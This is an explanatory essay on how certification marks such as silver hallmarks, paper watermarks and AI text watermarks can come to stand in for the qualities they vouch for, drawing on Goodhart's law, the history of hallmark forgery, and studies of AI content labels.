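# How certification marks come to replace the goals they stand for

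## What a certification mark is and how it can replace its goal

A certification mark is a stamp, certificate, grade or label that a testing body gives to whatever passes its test. Examples include the hallmark on silver, a fire-safety certificate, a university degree and the organic label on a bag of carrots. People rely on these marks when they care about a quality they cannot easily check themselves, such as the purity of the metal or the safety of the building. That quality is the goal, and the mark is only evidence of it. But once money, jobs and permissions depend on the mark, people may start to seek, defend or settle for it whether or not the goal is met.

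The certifier is the body that runs the test and grants the mark. The holder is the person, firm or product that carries the mark or is a candidate for it. The relying party is the buyer, employer, regulator or reader who uses the mark to make a decision. Much of the theory about certification marks comes from work on measures that aren't marks, including money-supply figures, exam results and a count of dead rats.

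### Why buyers need marks

Sellers often know more than buyers about what they sell. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) illustrates this with used cars. An owner learns over time whether a car is good or a "lemon", the American word for a bad one. Buyers cannot tell, so good and bad cars sell for the same price. At that price, owners of good cars would rather keep them. The cars left on the market are then worse on average, so buyers offer less, and more owners decide not to sell.

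Akerlof gave a numerical example in which this goes so far that no car sells at any price. The cars' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. Owners value a car at its quality and buyers value it at one and a half times its quality, so every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. At any price p up to 2, owners offer only the cars with quality below p, whose average quality is p/2. The average car on offer is therefore worth three quarters of p to a buyer, so nobody pays p.

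A mark that buyers trust can stop this, because it lets a good car sell for what it is worth. *The market for lemons*, a set of notes on the article, also lists warranties, brand names and licensing as remedies. Akerlof himself gave the example of schools. An untrained worker may have real talent, but a company cannot afford to use it until the schools have certified it. The certifier must also be credible, so pupils of unreliable schools lose opportunities.

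Car buyers eventually find out how good their car is, but buyers of "credence goods", a term that Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced in 1973, may not. *The Economics of Credence Goods* gives repairs, medical treatment and a taxi ride in an unknown city as examples. A customer notices that the car runs again but cannot judge whether it needed that repair, and may not even know which repair the garage carried out. In such markets, a customer's own experience does little to expose a bad certification mark.

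### From the goal to the reward

Certification works as a chain:

goal → tested property → test → mark → reward

For example, the goal of a school-leaving certificate is that pupils leave with the knowledge and skills they will need. An exam can't cover all of these, so the exam board picks a part that a written paper can cover, such as solving equations and writing an essay in an hour. That part is the tested property. The test is taking and scoring the exam, the mark is the grade on the certificate, and the reward is the university place or the job.

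A certification mark can fail to reflect its goal because of problems at any step. The tested property may represent the goal poorly, often because certifiers pick what is easy to measure. Barzel's *Measurement Cost and the Organization of Markets* gives the example of oranges, which are easy to weigh accurately, although buyers want taste and juice, which the skin hides. The test may then misjudge the property because a pupil is ill that day, an examiner adds up the score wrongly, or someone has seen the paper in advance. A bribe can turn a fail into a pass when the mark is awarded, and even an honest grade omits the detail in the pupil's answers. Finally, an employer may read more into the grade than the exam covered, or rely on it fifteen years later, when the holder has forgotten the algebra.

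Burdett (2020) found several of these faults in exam systems: cheating and bribery, errors, and questions that test things irrelevant outside school, such as rote learning. These faults do more harm where the stakes are higher. Burdett noted that in much of the developing world, school exams are often the only route to opportunity, so parents and the state put all their pressure behind whatever the exam measures.

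That pressure affects what schools teach. According to Burkhardt (2018), the types of task in high-stakes tests largely determine what teachers and pupils do in most classrooms, which Burkhardt sums up as "what you test is what you get". If an exam omits practical work, the omission does little harm while nobody cares much about the grade. Once university places depend on the grade, schools have a reason to stop teaching practical work.

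### Goodhart, Strathern and Campbell

The best-known statement of the problem came from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the growth of the money supply to control inflation. Money can be measured in several ways, and each country tended to choose the measure that had so far moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Charles Goodhart, an economist and former chief adviser to the Bank of England, wrote in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that some weakening was to be expected after the oil shock and the property boom and bust, but that the breakdown seemed most extreme in the measures the banks had chosen as targets.

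At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He meant it as a "humorous, throwaway line" and based it on limited observation. People still dispute whether it holds widely enough to count as a law, but the mechanism in the monetary case is fairly plain. Financial institutions can easily devise new types of asset (see the passage quoted in McIntyre, 2000), so when the authorities restrict one kind of money, business can move to a kind the target does not cover.

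*What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) gives an everyday example. Sales of wedding rings predict weddings and, a year or so later, births. But a government that restricted ring sales to slow population growth would fail, because couples can marry without a ring and have children without marrying.

The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the sentence that most people now quote as Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a ..." It appears in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities. Hood and Piotrowska point out in *Goodhart's Law and the Gaming of UK Public Spending Numbers* that she was following the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin. Her example was the 2.1, or upper-second-class degree, which distinguishes less between students the more everyone expects to get one. In a passage reproduced in Unintended Consequences' *A New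 Morality of Attainment (Goodhart's Law)*, she traced the habit of setting targets for performance back to Cambridge in 1792, when there was a proposal to give every exam answer a numerical score. Strathern's version of the law covers any measure and anyone who aims at it, whereas Goodhart had been talking about a relationship between two economic quantities under one kind of policy.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell had reached a similar conclusion in the 1970s. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) notes that his version arguably came first. Under Campbell's law, the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt the indicator, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Goodhart and Strathern described how a measure goes bad, but not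 how it can also damage the thing it measures.

In one of his cases, an experimental programme in Texarkana paid contractors to teach disadvantaged children, based on each pupil's gain in test scores. The contractors taught the answers to items on the final test and defended this by arguing that the agreed goal was, by definition, a better score on that one test.

### Regulators, agents and proxies

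Later writers have tried to bring these laws under one description. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) uses four terms. A regulator is any entity with an apparent goal, such as a government, a market or a population of peahens choosing mates. The goal is the state of affairs the regulator seeks. Agents are whatever the regulator rewards or selects. The proxy is the output or property of the agents that the regulator uses to approximate the goal.

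John and colleagues argue that a regulator can seldom skip the proxy and reward the goal directly, for three reasons. Many goals cannot be observed directly. No regulator can foresee every consequence of what agents do. And anyone who must choose consistently between options has to rank them, which in practice means reducing a great deal of information to a single scale.

In certification, the holder is the agent, and both the tested property and the mark are proxies. The regulator's work is usually split between the certifier, who measures, and the relying party, who supplies the reward by buying, hiring or admitting. Their interests can differ. John and colleagues allow for this by noting that a regulator in one system can be an agent in another, as when an exam board grades pupils and schools in turn choose between exam boards.

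### Proxy failure and proxy substitution

John and colleagues call a divergence between proxy and goal "proxy failure". The term is modelled on "market failure" and covers partial divergence as well as complete breakdown. Pressure towards proxy failure arises when rewards follow the proxy and agents have some way of raising it that does not raise the goal as much, even if nobody intends the divergence. This pressure does not always lead to failure. For example, school grades can inflate for years and still put pupils in roughly the right order.

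Proxy substitution happens when someone pursues, protects or accepts the proxy in place of the goal, rather than as a means to it. It differs from proxy failure, in which the proxy tracks the goal poorly, and either can occur without the other. A rough test for substitution is what the person would do on learning that the proxy no longer tracked the goal. Someone who still wanted the goal would drop the proxy or fix it, while someone who had made the substitution would carry on as before.

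| | The proxy still tracks the goal | The proxy has come apart from the goal |
|---|---|---|
| **People still care about the goal** | Teachers aim at general competence, and an achievement test gives a fair picture of it | Central banks want low inflation, but their chosen money-supply figure stops predicting it |
| **People pursue or accept the proxy instead** | Pupils study only for the grade, but the exam covers the skills they need | Hanoi's residents breed rats in order to sell the tails |

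The central banks never lost interest in inflation. Governor Bouey of the Bank of Canada reputedly said, "We did not leave the monetary targets; rather they left us." Pupils, by contrast, may care only about the grade. Burdett wrote that if an exam measures the skills students need to succeed in life, the weight everyone puts on it "is not a problem". In that case, even a pupil who cares only about the grade will learn the skills. But that pupil would have no motive to correct the exam if it began to measure them less well.

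John and colleagues recount that in 1902 French colonial officials in Hanoi, who feared plague, paid for dead rats. When the corpses piled up, the officials paid one cent for each tail instead, and residents delivered thousands of tails. Soon people saw live rats without tails in the city, and some residents had begun to farm rats. When the scheme ended, the breeders released their rats and the population surged.

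The remedies differ too. A broader exam with secret questions might have made the Texarkana scores meaningful again, but it would not have given the contractors any interest in what the children learned beyond the exam.

### Where substitution happens

One obvious way a mark can come to replace its goal is through the holder's response to being measured. As Wolf said in a lecture on educational assessment, "People, unlike beams, do not simply lie there when they are being measured." A holder who aims at the mark may still do honest work, like the pupil who studies for the grade. Raising the proxy by means that do not serve the goal is usually called gaming. Hood and Piotrowska point out that Goodhart's original statement did not contain the word, which came into wide use in economics and public administration only in the early 2000s. They reserve it for conduct short of lying. Their classic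 example is a cartoon, perhaps apocryphal, from the Soviet magazine *Krokodil*, in which a factory meets its annual target, set in tons, by making one gigantic nail, which is real and which no rule forbids.

Certifiers can also put the mark ahead of its goal when they protect its reputation, or the income it brings, and neglect what it is supposed to indicate. Goodhart wrote in *Goodhart's law* that authorities that have set a target often want to show success, and may hold back when they notice that the people they regulate are manipulating the result. Income can have a similar effect. Sahlgren (2014), in *Tests worth teaching to*, reports the argument of critics of competition between exam boards, who say that boards lower their standards to win customers. An organisation that both keeps the count and wants it to look good hardly needs to change its tests, because it can reclassify what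 it counts. Hood and Piotrowska repeat a British Treasury joke that officials can solve any fiscal crisis by reclassifying enough of the spending.

The relying party's part is easier to miss because it mostly consists of not looking at the quality itself. Marks are meant to be trusted when nothing better is available, and Akerlof's employer, who cannot see an applicant's talent, has little choice. Substitution begins when the relying party would ignore the quality even if it were visible. For example, a manager might have a fine sample of someone's work on the desk and still ask only for the degree certificate. University audit, as Strathern described it, partly fits this pattern. It examines what an institution provides for education more than the education of its students, so a funder can receive a good rating without learning much about what the students know.

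A relying party who checks only the mark also changes everyone else's incentives. If employers look only at the certificate, a school can't improve its standing with them by teaching what the exam leaves out, and an exam board that makes its exam harder loses customers to its rivals.

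## The hallmark and the silver it vouches for

Pure silver is too soft to make a good fork or teapot, so silversmiths mix it with copper. Buyers can't see how much copper is in the mixture, so a smith can profit by adding too much. Since 1300 English law has required someone other than the maker to test the metal and stamp what passes. The goal is to keep smiths from cheating buyers, and the property tested is fineness, the share of the metal that is silver.

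### How a piece gets its marks

The usual standard is sterling. The *Plate Duty Act, 1719*, as published in the Irish Statute Book, defined it as at least 11 ounces and 2 pennyweight of fine silver in every troy pound. A troy pound is 12 ounces and a pennyweight is a twentieth of an ounce, so the standard is 11.1 parts in 12, or 92.5%.

In the traditional assay, or test, the assayer scrapes a little metal off the piece, weighs it and heats it with lead in a small porous cup. The lead and copper soak into the cup and leave a bead of silver. The piece passes if the bead weighs at least 92.5% as much as the scraping.

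Edward I ordered that no silver vessel leave its maker's hands until it bore a leopard's head, according to the *History of the Company* from the Goldsmiths' Company, London's guild of gold and silver workers. The guild's wardens went from shop to shop, testing the wares and striking the mark. From 1363 each smith also had to strike a personal mark.

The system changed in 1478, when a statute made the Company itself liable for wares that turned out to be below standard. The Goldsmiths' Company's *Our History* describes how the wardens responded. They set up an assay office at Goldsmiths' Hall under a full-time assayer, and smiths now had to bring their work there, which is probably where the word "hallmark" comes from. The wardens also added a letter of the alphabet that changed every year. A walking lion joined the other marks in the 1540s, for reasons that no surviving record explains.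 After that, a piece of London sterling normally carried four marks:

| Mark | Who struck it | What it recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Maker's mark | The silversmith | Who had made the piece |
| Leopard's head | Goldsmiths' Hall | That the London office had tested it |
| Lion | Goldsmiths' Hall | That it was sterling |
| Date letter | Goldsmiths' Hall | The year of the test |

The date letter was there to help the Company, not buyers. If a bad piece turned up years later, the Company could use the letter to find out which official had let it through. By the Company's account, the letter identified the Touch Warden, who supervised the assay that year. Trevor Downes, in his background notes to Foster's 1899 article *Spurious Marks on English Silver*, names the assay master instead, and adds that nobody meant the letter as "a handy reference for the collector".

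Higher fineness does not always make better silverware. In 1697 Parliament raised the standard to about 95.8% silver, because smiths were melting down coins to meet the demand for silverware. The 1719 Act brought sterling back, on the grounds that silverware of the old standard had proved "more serviceable and durable". A good spoon needs the right fineness and good workmanship, and the assay does not measure workmanship.

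### The sixpenny duty

The same Act put a tax of sixpence a troy ounce on silver plate from 1 June 1720. McKinley explains in *The Background to "Duty Dodgers"* how the government collected it. Each smith sent a list of newly hallmarked wares to the nearest Excise Office. Officers then came to the workshop, weighed the pieces and recorded the duty, and the smith had up to six weeks to pay. Because the duty fell on hallmarked plate, a smith who avoided the hallmark also avoided the tax.

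At sixpence an ounce, the tax on a 30-ounce coffee pot was 180 pence, or 15 shillings at twelve pence to the shilling. The tax on a 2-ounce dish was one shilling. A smith who sent in the dish, paid the shilling and then moved its marks to the pot saved 14 shillings. If he took the marks from an old piece made before the tax began, he saved all 15.

Smiths found several ways to do this. Some left plate unmarked, including Paul de Lamerie, one of the most famous silversmiths of the day. His customers perhaps thought his name was guarantee enough. Others struck their own mark several times, so that the row of stamps looked like a hallmark. According to McKinley, the most common way to fake a hallmark was to cut genuine marks out of old or small pieces and solder them into new ones. People in the trade call this transposition and the resulting pieces "duty dodgers".

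*Antique Silver and the Law*, the Goldsmiths' Company Assay Office's guide for antique dealers, describes another method, used from about 1730 to 1750, that needed no cutting. To make a "soft punch," a forger heated a metal with a lower melting point than silver, pressed it into a genuine set of marks and let it cool, then used it to stamp a new piece. The impressions were often shallow and blurred. On several pieces by the silversmith Edward Feline, the maker's mark is much sharper than the other marks because Feline could legally own a steel punch for it.

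The penalty for transposition was a £500 fine, and later transportation. Risking £500 to save 15 shillings makes financial sense only if fewer than one pot in about 670 leads to a fine. McKinley thinks the practice was fairly widespread, so many smiths must have thought they were very unlikely to be caught.

When a smith moved hallmarks onto a pot from another object, the marks were genuine, but the assayer had tested only the other object. The pot may well have been sterling, since the smith wanted to escape a tax and had no need to cheat on the metal. Still, nobody at Goldsmiths' Hall had tested it, so the buyer was relying on the smith's honesty while believing that the Hall had checked. The smith wanted the mark only because buyers expected to see one, which is proxy substitution by the holder.

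### The law and punches of 1739

The Goldsmiths' Company, which had some responsibility for enforcing the law, appointed a committee of its members to draft a new one. De Lamerie, who had left some of his own plate unmarked, was on the committee. The draft set out which wares smiths had to send for marking and which were exempt, what the Company could charge, and the penalties. It reached the Commons in February 1738 but became law only in June 1739. Smiths had to destroy their old makers' marks and register new ones, with their initials in a new style of lettering, partly in the hope of exposing counterfeits.

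The Company also planned to change the shape of its own punches when the new law came in, but the royal assent was late, so it introduced that year's date letter on 6 June in the old shield-shaped outline. It switched to punches with indented outlines on 18 July 1739 and used them until May 1756.

These outlines now help expose moved marks. If a piece carries the indented marks but its style belongs to another period, someone has probably transferred them. McKinley also describes a coffee pot whose marks would not have come from a single visit to the Hall, because its date letter has the outline used before 1739 while its lion and leopard's head have the later one.

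Other clues include traces of solder and marks in the wrong place. Eighteenth-century salvers usually had their marks in a straight line or gentle curve, but coffee pots had them in a line to the right of the handle or in a cluster under the base. A row of salver marks on the bottom of a coffee pot is therefore suspicious. A buyer can often find the seam around the inserted patch by breathing on the silver, because the condensation shows it. But as McKinley pointed out in 2012, the wider public knows little of this, and people still transpose marks today.

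In 1758 Parliament replaced the duty by weight with a flat charge on makers of £2 a year, which rose to £5 the following year, McKinley reports in *The Duty and Exportation Marks on English Silver Plate*. Makers then owed the same tax on a heavy pot as on a light one, so they could no longer save tax by moving marks. The duty by weight returned in 1784, with a stamp of the monarch's head to show that the maker had paid, and forgery to avoid the duty returned too. In 1821 prosecutors at the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, accused a master silversmith of selling six spoons with a forged mark to cheat the king of the duty, as *The Trial of William Weston, Master Silversmith* records. Parliament abolished the tax in 1890.

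### Forgers who sold age

By then forgers had a better reason to fake hallmarks, because collectors wanted antique silver. Downes writes that few people cared about it until the middle of the nineteenth century, and that owners melted it down when they needed money or fashions changed. In 1853 Octavius Morgan published the first successful key to the London date letters. Collectors could now tell the year of a piece from a letter that the Company had introduced to keep track of its own officials. Demand for old silver soon exceeded the supply.

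In July 1898 police and assay officials raided the premises of Reuben Lyon, a dealer in High Holborn, and seized more than 300 pieces of modern silver with forged or transferred marks. The Goldsmiths' Company never prosecuted him for forgery. Hansard's record of the Commons debate of 27 February 1899 shows that its lawyers saw too little evidence that he knew the marks were false, so it recovered a penalty of £10 for each article, more than £3,000 in all. Some later accounts, including the Goldsmiths' Company Assay Office's *Information on the case relating to Peter Ashley-Russell*, wrongly say he was found guilty of forgery.

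The following March, officers searched the house of Charles Twinam, a working silversmith in Holloway. They found dozens of punches, some in a locked box in the kitchen cupboard, and silver that included 222 spoons and 72 forks. The evidence appears in *The Trial of Charles Twinam, Silversmith*. Herbert Robinson, chief officer of the Assay Office, testified that the false marks would deceive "a fairly experienced person". James Garrard, a silversmith with fifty years' experience, dated the pieces by how the maker had worked and polished them, and thought some were less than two months old. Twinam said that a travelling dealer had left the punches with him in a parcel fourteen years earlier. The jury convicted him, and he received five years' penal servitude.

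Nobody at the trial suggested that Twinam's silver was below standard. The judge had it melted down to cover the Company's costs. Twinam's customers were paying for age, and the lion and leopard's head mattered because they made the date letter believable.

Forgers of this kind tend to choose pieces that buyers won't examine closely. Foster observed in 1899 that an earlier date should make a piece worth more, but also makes a buyer look harder at it. Most of the seized pieces therefore bore dates between 1760 and 1809. The Goldsmiths' Company's *Smoking guns and instruments of deception* likewise says that a cream jug from Lyon's stock attracted little attention because so much genuine silver survives from those years.

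Peter Ashley-Russell sold silver with false marks, largely through internet auctions, where buyers saw only photographs. Most of the pieces in his case carried false dates between 1679 and 1782, and the early spoons would have been valuable if genuine. He also turned old spoons into forks, which sell for more, and struck false marks on genuine pieces whose own marks had worn away. Police raided his house in 2007 and found 53 false punches, and in 2008 a court sentenced him to three years in prison. The Goldsmiths' Review's *Counterfeit cases* puts his output at around 450 pieces. The Assay Office noted that one of his spoons was foreign silver of a lower standard, but the main fraud was again about age.

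### Good silver with moved marks

Suppose a coffee pot from about 1730 is sterling throughout, but its maker soldered in the marks from an older dish. It is still illegal to sell the pot as it stands, even though the tax ended long ago, the maker is dead and a laboratory can confirm the metal. The *Hallmarking Act 1973* makes it an offence to take a mark from one article of precious metal in order to put it on another, "whether of precious metal or not", so the quality of the second article makes no difference.

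A dealer may describe an unmarked piece as silver if it is at least 80% silver and there is reasonable proof that it dates from before 1950. Parliament can therefore seem to care more about hallmarks than about silver content, since the law permits the sale of an unmarked pre-1950 pot that is 80% silver but forbids the sale of a pot that is 92.5% silver if its marks have been moved.

The treatment of the pot suggests that the law's purpose is not to preserve stamps, since an assay office may strike out a genuine eighteenth-century one and offer to test the metal instead. Section 7 of the Act, *Treatment by assay offices of unauthorised marks*, lets an assay office cancel marks that no office lawfully struck on that article. The Goldsmiths' Company Assay Office's *Goldsmiths' Hallmark Authentication Committee* explains that the owner can then submit the pot for testing and a modern hallmark,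 or have it stamped with the office's own mark and a case number. Either way, the pot survives and its owner can sell it.

The better explanation is that the law protects the mark as evidence for everyone else. A hallmark saves buyers from having to test silver themselves. If moved marks were legal whenever the metal was good, buyers would need an assay to tell whether a marked pot was good silver. Owners of genuine pieces would lose too, because buyers would trust their marks less. There is some evidence that this happens. The Assay Office reports that in the second half of the twentieth century, some fake early spoons were so hard to detect that they affected the whole market for early spoons. Sir Stafford Northcote, an MP who pressed for tougher prosecutions after the Lyon case, was worried about the falling value of genuine heirlooms.

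The Act protects more than fineness. It is illegal to alter a hallmarked piece so that its use changes, for example by turning a tankard into a hot-water jug, unless an assay office approves. That can apply even when nobody has added silver and the metal is as fine as before. In such cases the law can only be protecting what people infer about the object's age and original form. Someone who saw marks of 1760 on the jug would naturally think it had been a jug in 1760. The law allows ordinary repairs, and a patch weighing up to five grams needs no new mark.

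The law seems to protect the stamp as evidence rather than for its own sake. But it now protects a kind of evidence that Edward I's wardens were not trying to provide, and the people who rely on it most are collectors.

### What collectors pay for

Collectors pay a good deal for the date letter and the maker's mark. McKinley notes that if the Assay Office cancels the marks that were moved onto a fake eighteenth-century jug, finds the metal to be sterling and gives the jug a modern hallmark, it is worth less than a genuine one. The silver is just as fine, so the difference in value must come from something other than its purity.

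A collector who wants an old object by a known maker treats the date letter as evidence of age, not as a substitute for it. If this collector learns that a "1784" cream jug came from Twinam's workshop, they will no longer pay the old price, however good the marks look. The hallmark was created to serve a different goal, but it happens to serve this one well. Under UK law, the date letter has been a voluntary part of the hallmark since 1999, while the fineness mark remains compulsory.

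Some people do collect the marks themselves. For about seven months in 1784 and 1785, assay offices struck a small standing figure of Britannia on exported silver to show that the maker had reclaimed the duty. Silversmiths complained that the punch damaged finished work, and Parliament withdrew it. Collectors now seek out the mark because it is rare. McKinley says that even a piece with cancelled marks can be worth nearly as much as a genuine one to someone who collects odd marks. These collectors want the mark as a curiosity rather than for what it certifies, so this isn't substitution either.

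A hallmark begins to replace the goal it stands for when a buyer who wants old silver stops examining the piece itself. In 2008 an auction house offered a collection of more than 120 bosun's calls, the whistles that sailors use to pipe people aboard. According to the auctioneers, the collection had been formed on the advice of an elderly antiquarian, who bought all the calls he found in antique shops in Brighton, London and elsewhere. British or Irish hallmarks appeared on 88 of the calls, and two specialists had doubts about roughly 50 of those. Someone had made the flat "keel" of each doubtful call from an old dessert knife, with a genuine hallmark that would have passed inspection, and the rest from modern metal. But some of the marks belonged to well-known cutlers, and at least one call carried the extra mark of a workman who made knives and forks, which would have given a buyer good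 reason to examine the rest of the metal.

Ashley-Russell's worn pieces are harder to judge. They really were old, and he added false marks because clear marks raise the price. Buyers may sensibly pay more for clear marks because these leave less doubt about the date, or they may prefer a piece with clear marks to an equally old one without clear marks. To find out which, a dealer could have a worn piece dated by analysing its alloy and then offer it beside a similar piece with clear marks. If buyers accepted the dating and still paid less for the worn piece, the remaining difference would be the price of the marks themselves.

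In 1899, Foster advised collectors never to pay "fancy prices" unless the marks were complete and identifiable. That protects buyers from careless forgers, who often left out the date letter, but not from a forger with a full set of good punches. In its guide, written after another century of forgeries, the Assay Office gives more cautious advice: "As with all fakes, do not just look at the marks." A skilled forger can cut a convincing punch, but hundreds of years of wear are extremely hard to imitate. It therefore tells buyers to examine the silver's decoration, colour and surface, to be suspicious of engraving that looks new, and to find out who has owned the piece before.

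## The watermark, from paper to AI output

A watermark normally shows only where something came from, such as a paper mill, a central bank or a company's AI, whereas a hallmark on silver shows that someone tested the metal. Nobody has to check the quality of a sheet of paper or a paragraph before adding a watermark, but people may still judge quality by it. The European Union now requires AI companies to mark what their systems produce, partly in the hope of reducing deception.

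### Watermarks in paper

Italian papermakers were using watermarks by the 1280s. To make a sheet, they dipped a mould, a wooden frame with a mesh of fine wires, into a vat of wet pulp and lifted it out. Water drained through the mesh and left a mat of fibres. A design in bent wire, sewn onto the mesh, stood slightly higher, so less pulp settled over it. The paper was thinner there, and the design appeared as pale lines when someone held the sheet up to the light.

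A watermark's design was often a mill's emblem or the maker's initials. Some designs also indicated the size of the sheet. The foolscap size is named after a jester's cap in the watermark, and stationers kept the name long after makers had dropped the cap.

A mill could put its emblem in a bad sheet as easily as in a good one, so the emblem was a mark of origin, like the maker's mark on silver. The lion on sterling, by contrast, is a mark of quality, which a piece should receive only after passing a test. Origin can still be indirect evidence of quality. A buyer who knew that a mill made good paper had reason to look for its emblem, which gave other mills a reason to copy it. Watermarks could also become uninformative without copying. From 1742, French rules required a date in the watermark, and many mills kept using "1742" for years afterwards, which satisfied the rules but no longer showed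 when the paper was made.

Banknotes use watermarks because a printing press can't reproduce them. The design forms while the paper is wet, so a forger needs to make paper as well as print on it. The Bank of England has used watermarked paper since the 1690s. On many modern notes, gradual changes in the paper's thickness produce a portrait in light and dark shades. Anyone can check the watermark by holding the note up to a window.

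### How a text watermark works

The watermark in AI-written text is a statistical pattern in the choice of words. Readers can't see it, and finding it takes a computer and usually a secret key.

Language models such as ChatGPT and Claude write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and often several words would do equally well. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". Either "overcast" or "grey" could come next, and a random number normally determines which. A text watermark uses choices like this one.

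Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed a method that is fairly easy to follow. Treating each token as a word, it works like this:

1. Before the model chooses a word, a secret rule picks out part of the vocabulary at random as "green". The green words make up a fixed share of the vocabulary, and the selection changes from one position to the next.
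2. The program makes the green words slightly more likely. The model can still use another word where no green one fits.
3. Later, a detector that knows the rule works out which words were green at each position and counts how many of them the text contains.

Someone who writes without the rule will still use some green words by chance. If a quarter of the vocabulary is green each time, about a quarter of that person's words will be. The detector measures how far the count exceeds this:

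z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

Here g is the number of green words, T is the total number of words, and γ is the share of green words expected by chance. The numerator is the surplus of green words over the number expected, and the denominator is the standard deviation, roughly how much the count normally varies by chance.

Suppose a passage has 200 words, γ is 0.25 and the detector counts 80 green words. Chance would give about 50, so the surplus is 30. The standard deviation is √(200 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 6.1, which makes z about 4.9. If every word were an independent draw, about one in 450,000 unmarked passages would reach 80 green words.

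Short passages give much weaker evidence. In a 50-word text with the same proportion of green words, the detector would count 20, compared with 12.5 expected by chance. Then z is only about 2.4, and roughly one unmarked passage in 70 would have at least as many green words.

*OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports the same effect of length in tests of textGrain, a newer watermark that OpenAI introduced in October 2026. The detector was set to flag about 1% of unmarked passages by mistake. In writing about psychology, it caught roughly four in five marked passages of 200 tokens and 19 in 20 of 400 tokens. Detection was substantially worse for mathematics, where the writer has less choice of words. In another of Anthropic's examples, a model that has written "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia" has only one sensible next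 word, which leaves no choice for a watermark to influence.

Claude's watermark is a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. It keeps the model's odds for each word the same, rather than simply pushing the model towards a list of green words, but makes the choice using a secret key and the preceding words instead of a random number. Anthropic compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The moves look just as random to the players, but someone who knows pi could later work out where they came from. When Google gave some Gemini users watermarked answers, their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings showed no statistically significant difference from those for ordinary answers.

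### Marks in use in late 2026

SynthID is also the name of Google's watermarks for images, audio and video. According to PPC Land's *Explaining SynthID*, it began in August 2023 as a trial for images and had marked more than 100 billion images and videos by May 2026. Massin's *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (2026) lists Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI among Google's partners.

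The large companies have made different choices about watermarking text. Anthropic watermarks the output of supported Claude models everywhere. OpenAI uses textGrain for eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU, and business customers elsewhere can turn it on. Google's Gemini also uses SynthID for text, although it isn't always easy to find out where. In the developer-forum thread *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, someone first answered wrongly, then checked with the team and reported that the text did have a watermark.

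Many images and other files also carry a signed provenance record in a format called C2PA, after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, the industry group behind it. The record sits in the file's metadata and can describe where the file came from, which tool made it and how someone edited it. The issuer signs the record digitally so that software can check who issued it and whether anyone has altered it since.

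OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains why the company uses both C2PA records and watermarks for images. A C2PA record can hold much more information than a watermark, but it may disappear when someone takes a screenshot or converts the file. A watermark is part of the image, so it is more likely to survive. Editing or rewording can still weaken a watermark until a detector misses it, and people can sometimes imitate one on material that the company's AI never produced.

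### What a mark does and does not show

Accurate and useful content can carry an AI watermark, though someone who finds the mark may conclude that the content is false or worthless. For example, a doctor who writes accurate advice in Polish and asks Claude to translate it will get back watermarked text, because Claude chose every word of the translation. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* also mentions proofreading, summarising and file conversion as ways somebody else's work can acquire a mark. A detector can't distinguish a passage Claude wrote from one it edited heavily.

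The opposite mistake is to assume that unmarked content is human-made. AI text can go undetected because it is too short, comes from an older model, or has lost its mark through editing. A detector for Claude's watermark also won't recognise OpenAI's. OpenAI therefore treats a negative result from its image checker as inconclusive about whether its tools made the image. And even if a person did write an unmarked article, it may still be false.

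People can easily read too much into a signed record in another way. Suppose a camera attaches a valid C2PA record to a photograph of a flooded street, and someone posts the picture with a caption naming the wrong city. The signature and photograph are genuine, but the post is false. OpenAI warns users of its checker that a provenance signal does not identify who created the content or why.

| Mark | What a genuine one supports | What it leaves open |
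|---|---|---|
| Lion on sterling silver | The metal passed a test of fineness | Whether the piece is well made |
| Paper watermark | The sheet came from a particular mill | Whether the paper is good |
| AI text watermark | A company's model probably helped to produce the text | Who had the ideas, and whether they are right |
| C2PA record | A particular issuer signed this account of the file | Whether the caption or the message is true |

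Readers can still reasonably let a mark of origin affect their trust in an article. If they know that one source makes more mistakes than another, an article's origin is evidence about its accuracy. But it is a mistake to judge the article by the mark alone when they can check the article itself.

### How labels change belief

Studies of visible AI labels have found different results depending on what they measured. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports a survey experiment on 1,601 Americans, using AI-written messages about four public policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student-athletes. The researchers randomly told participants that an expert AI model had written the message, or that a human policy expert had, or told them nothing about the author. The labels made no significant difference to how persuasive the messages were.

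Labels can affect judgments of accuracy, however. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports an experiment on a random sample of UK adults. Half saw an article with an AI label, and half saw it without one. Those who saw the label thought the article was less accurate, though the broader effects were limited. Earlier experiments had produced conflicting results on whether labels reduce credibility, and the paper suggests this may be partly because they relied on volunteers.

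In the UK experiment, the label lowered people's opinion of an article even though its contents were the same. Their reaction was not necessarily irrational, since they may have had reasons to distrust AI writing in general. But a label with this effect will also reduce readers' trust in an article that is accurate.

*Unspectacular Feed* (2026) summarises an experiment in which labels made people less likely to believe false claims that came with AI-generated images. But participants also became more sceptical of true claims with labelled images, and more willing to believe false claims illustrated with human-made ones. They seem to have taken the missing label as a sign that a post was trustworthy. Labelling AI images could therefore leave someone worse informed if most of the false posts in their feed use ordinary photographs.

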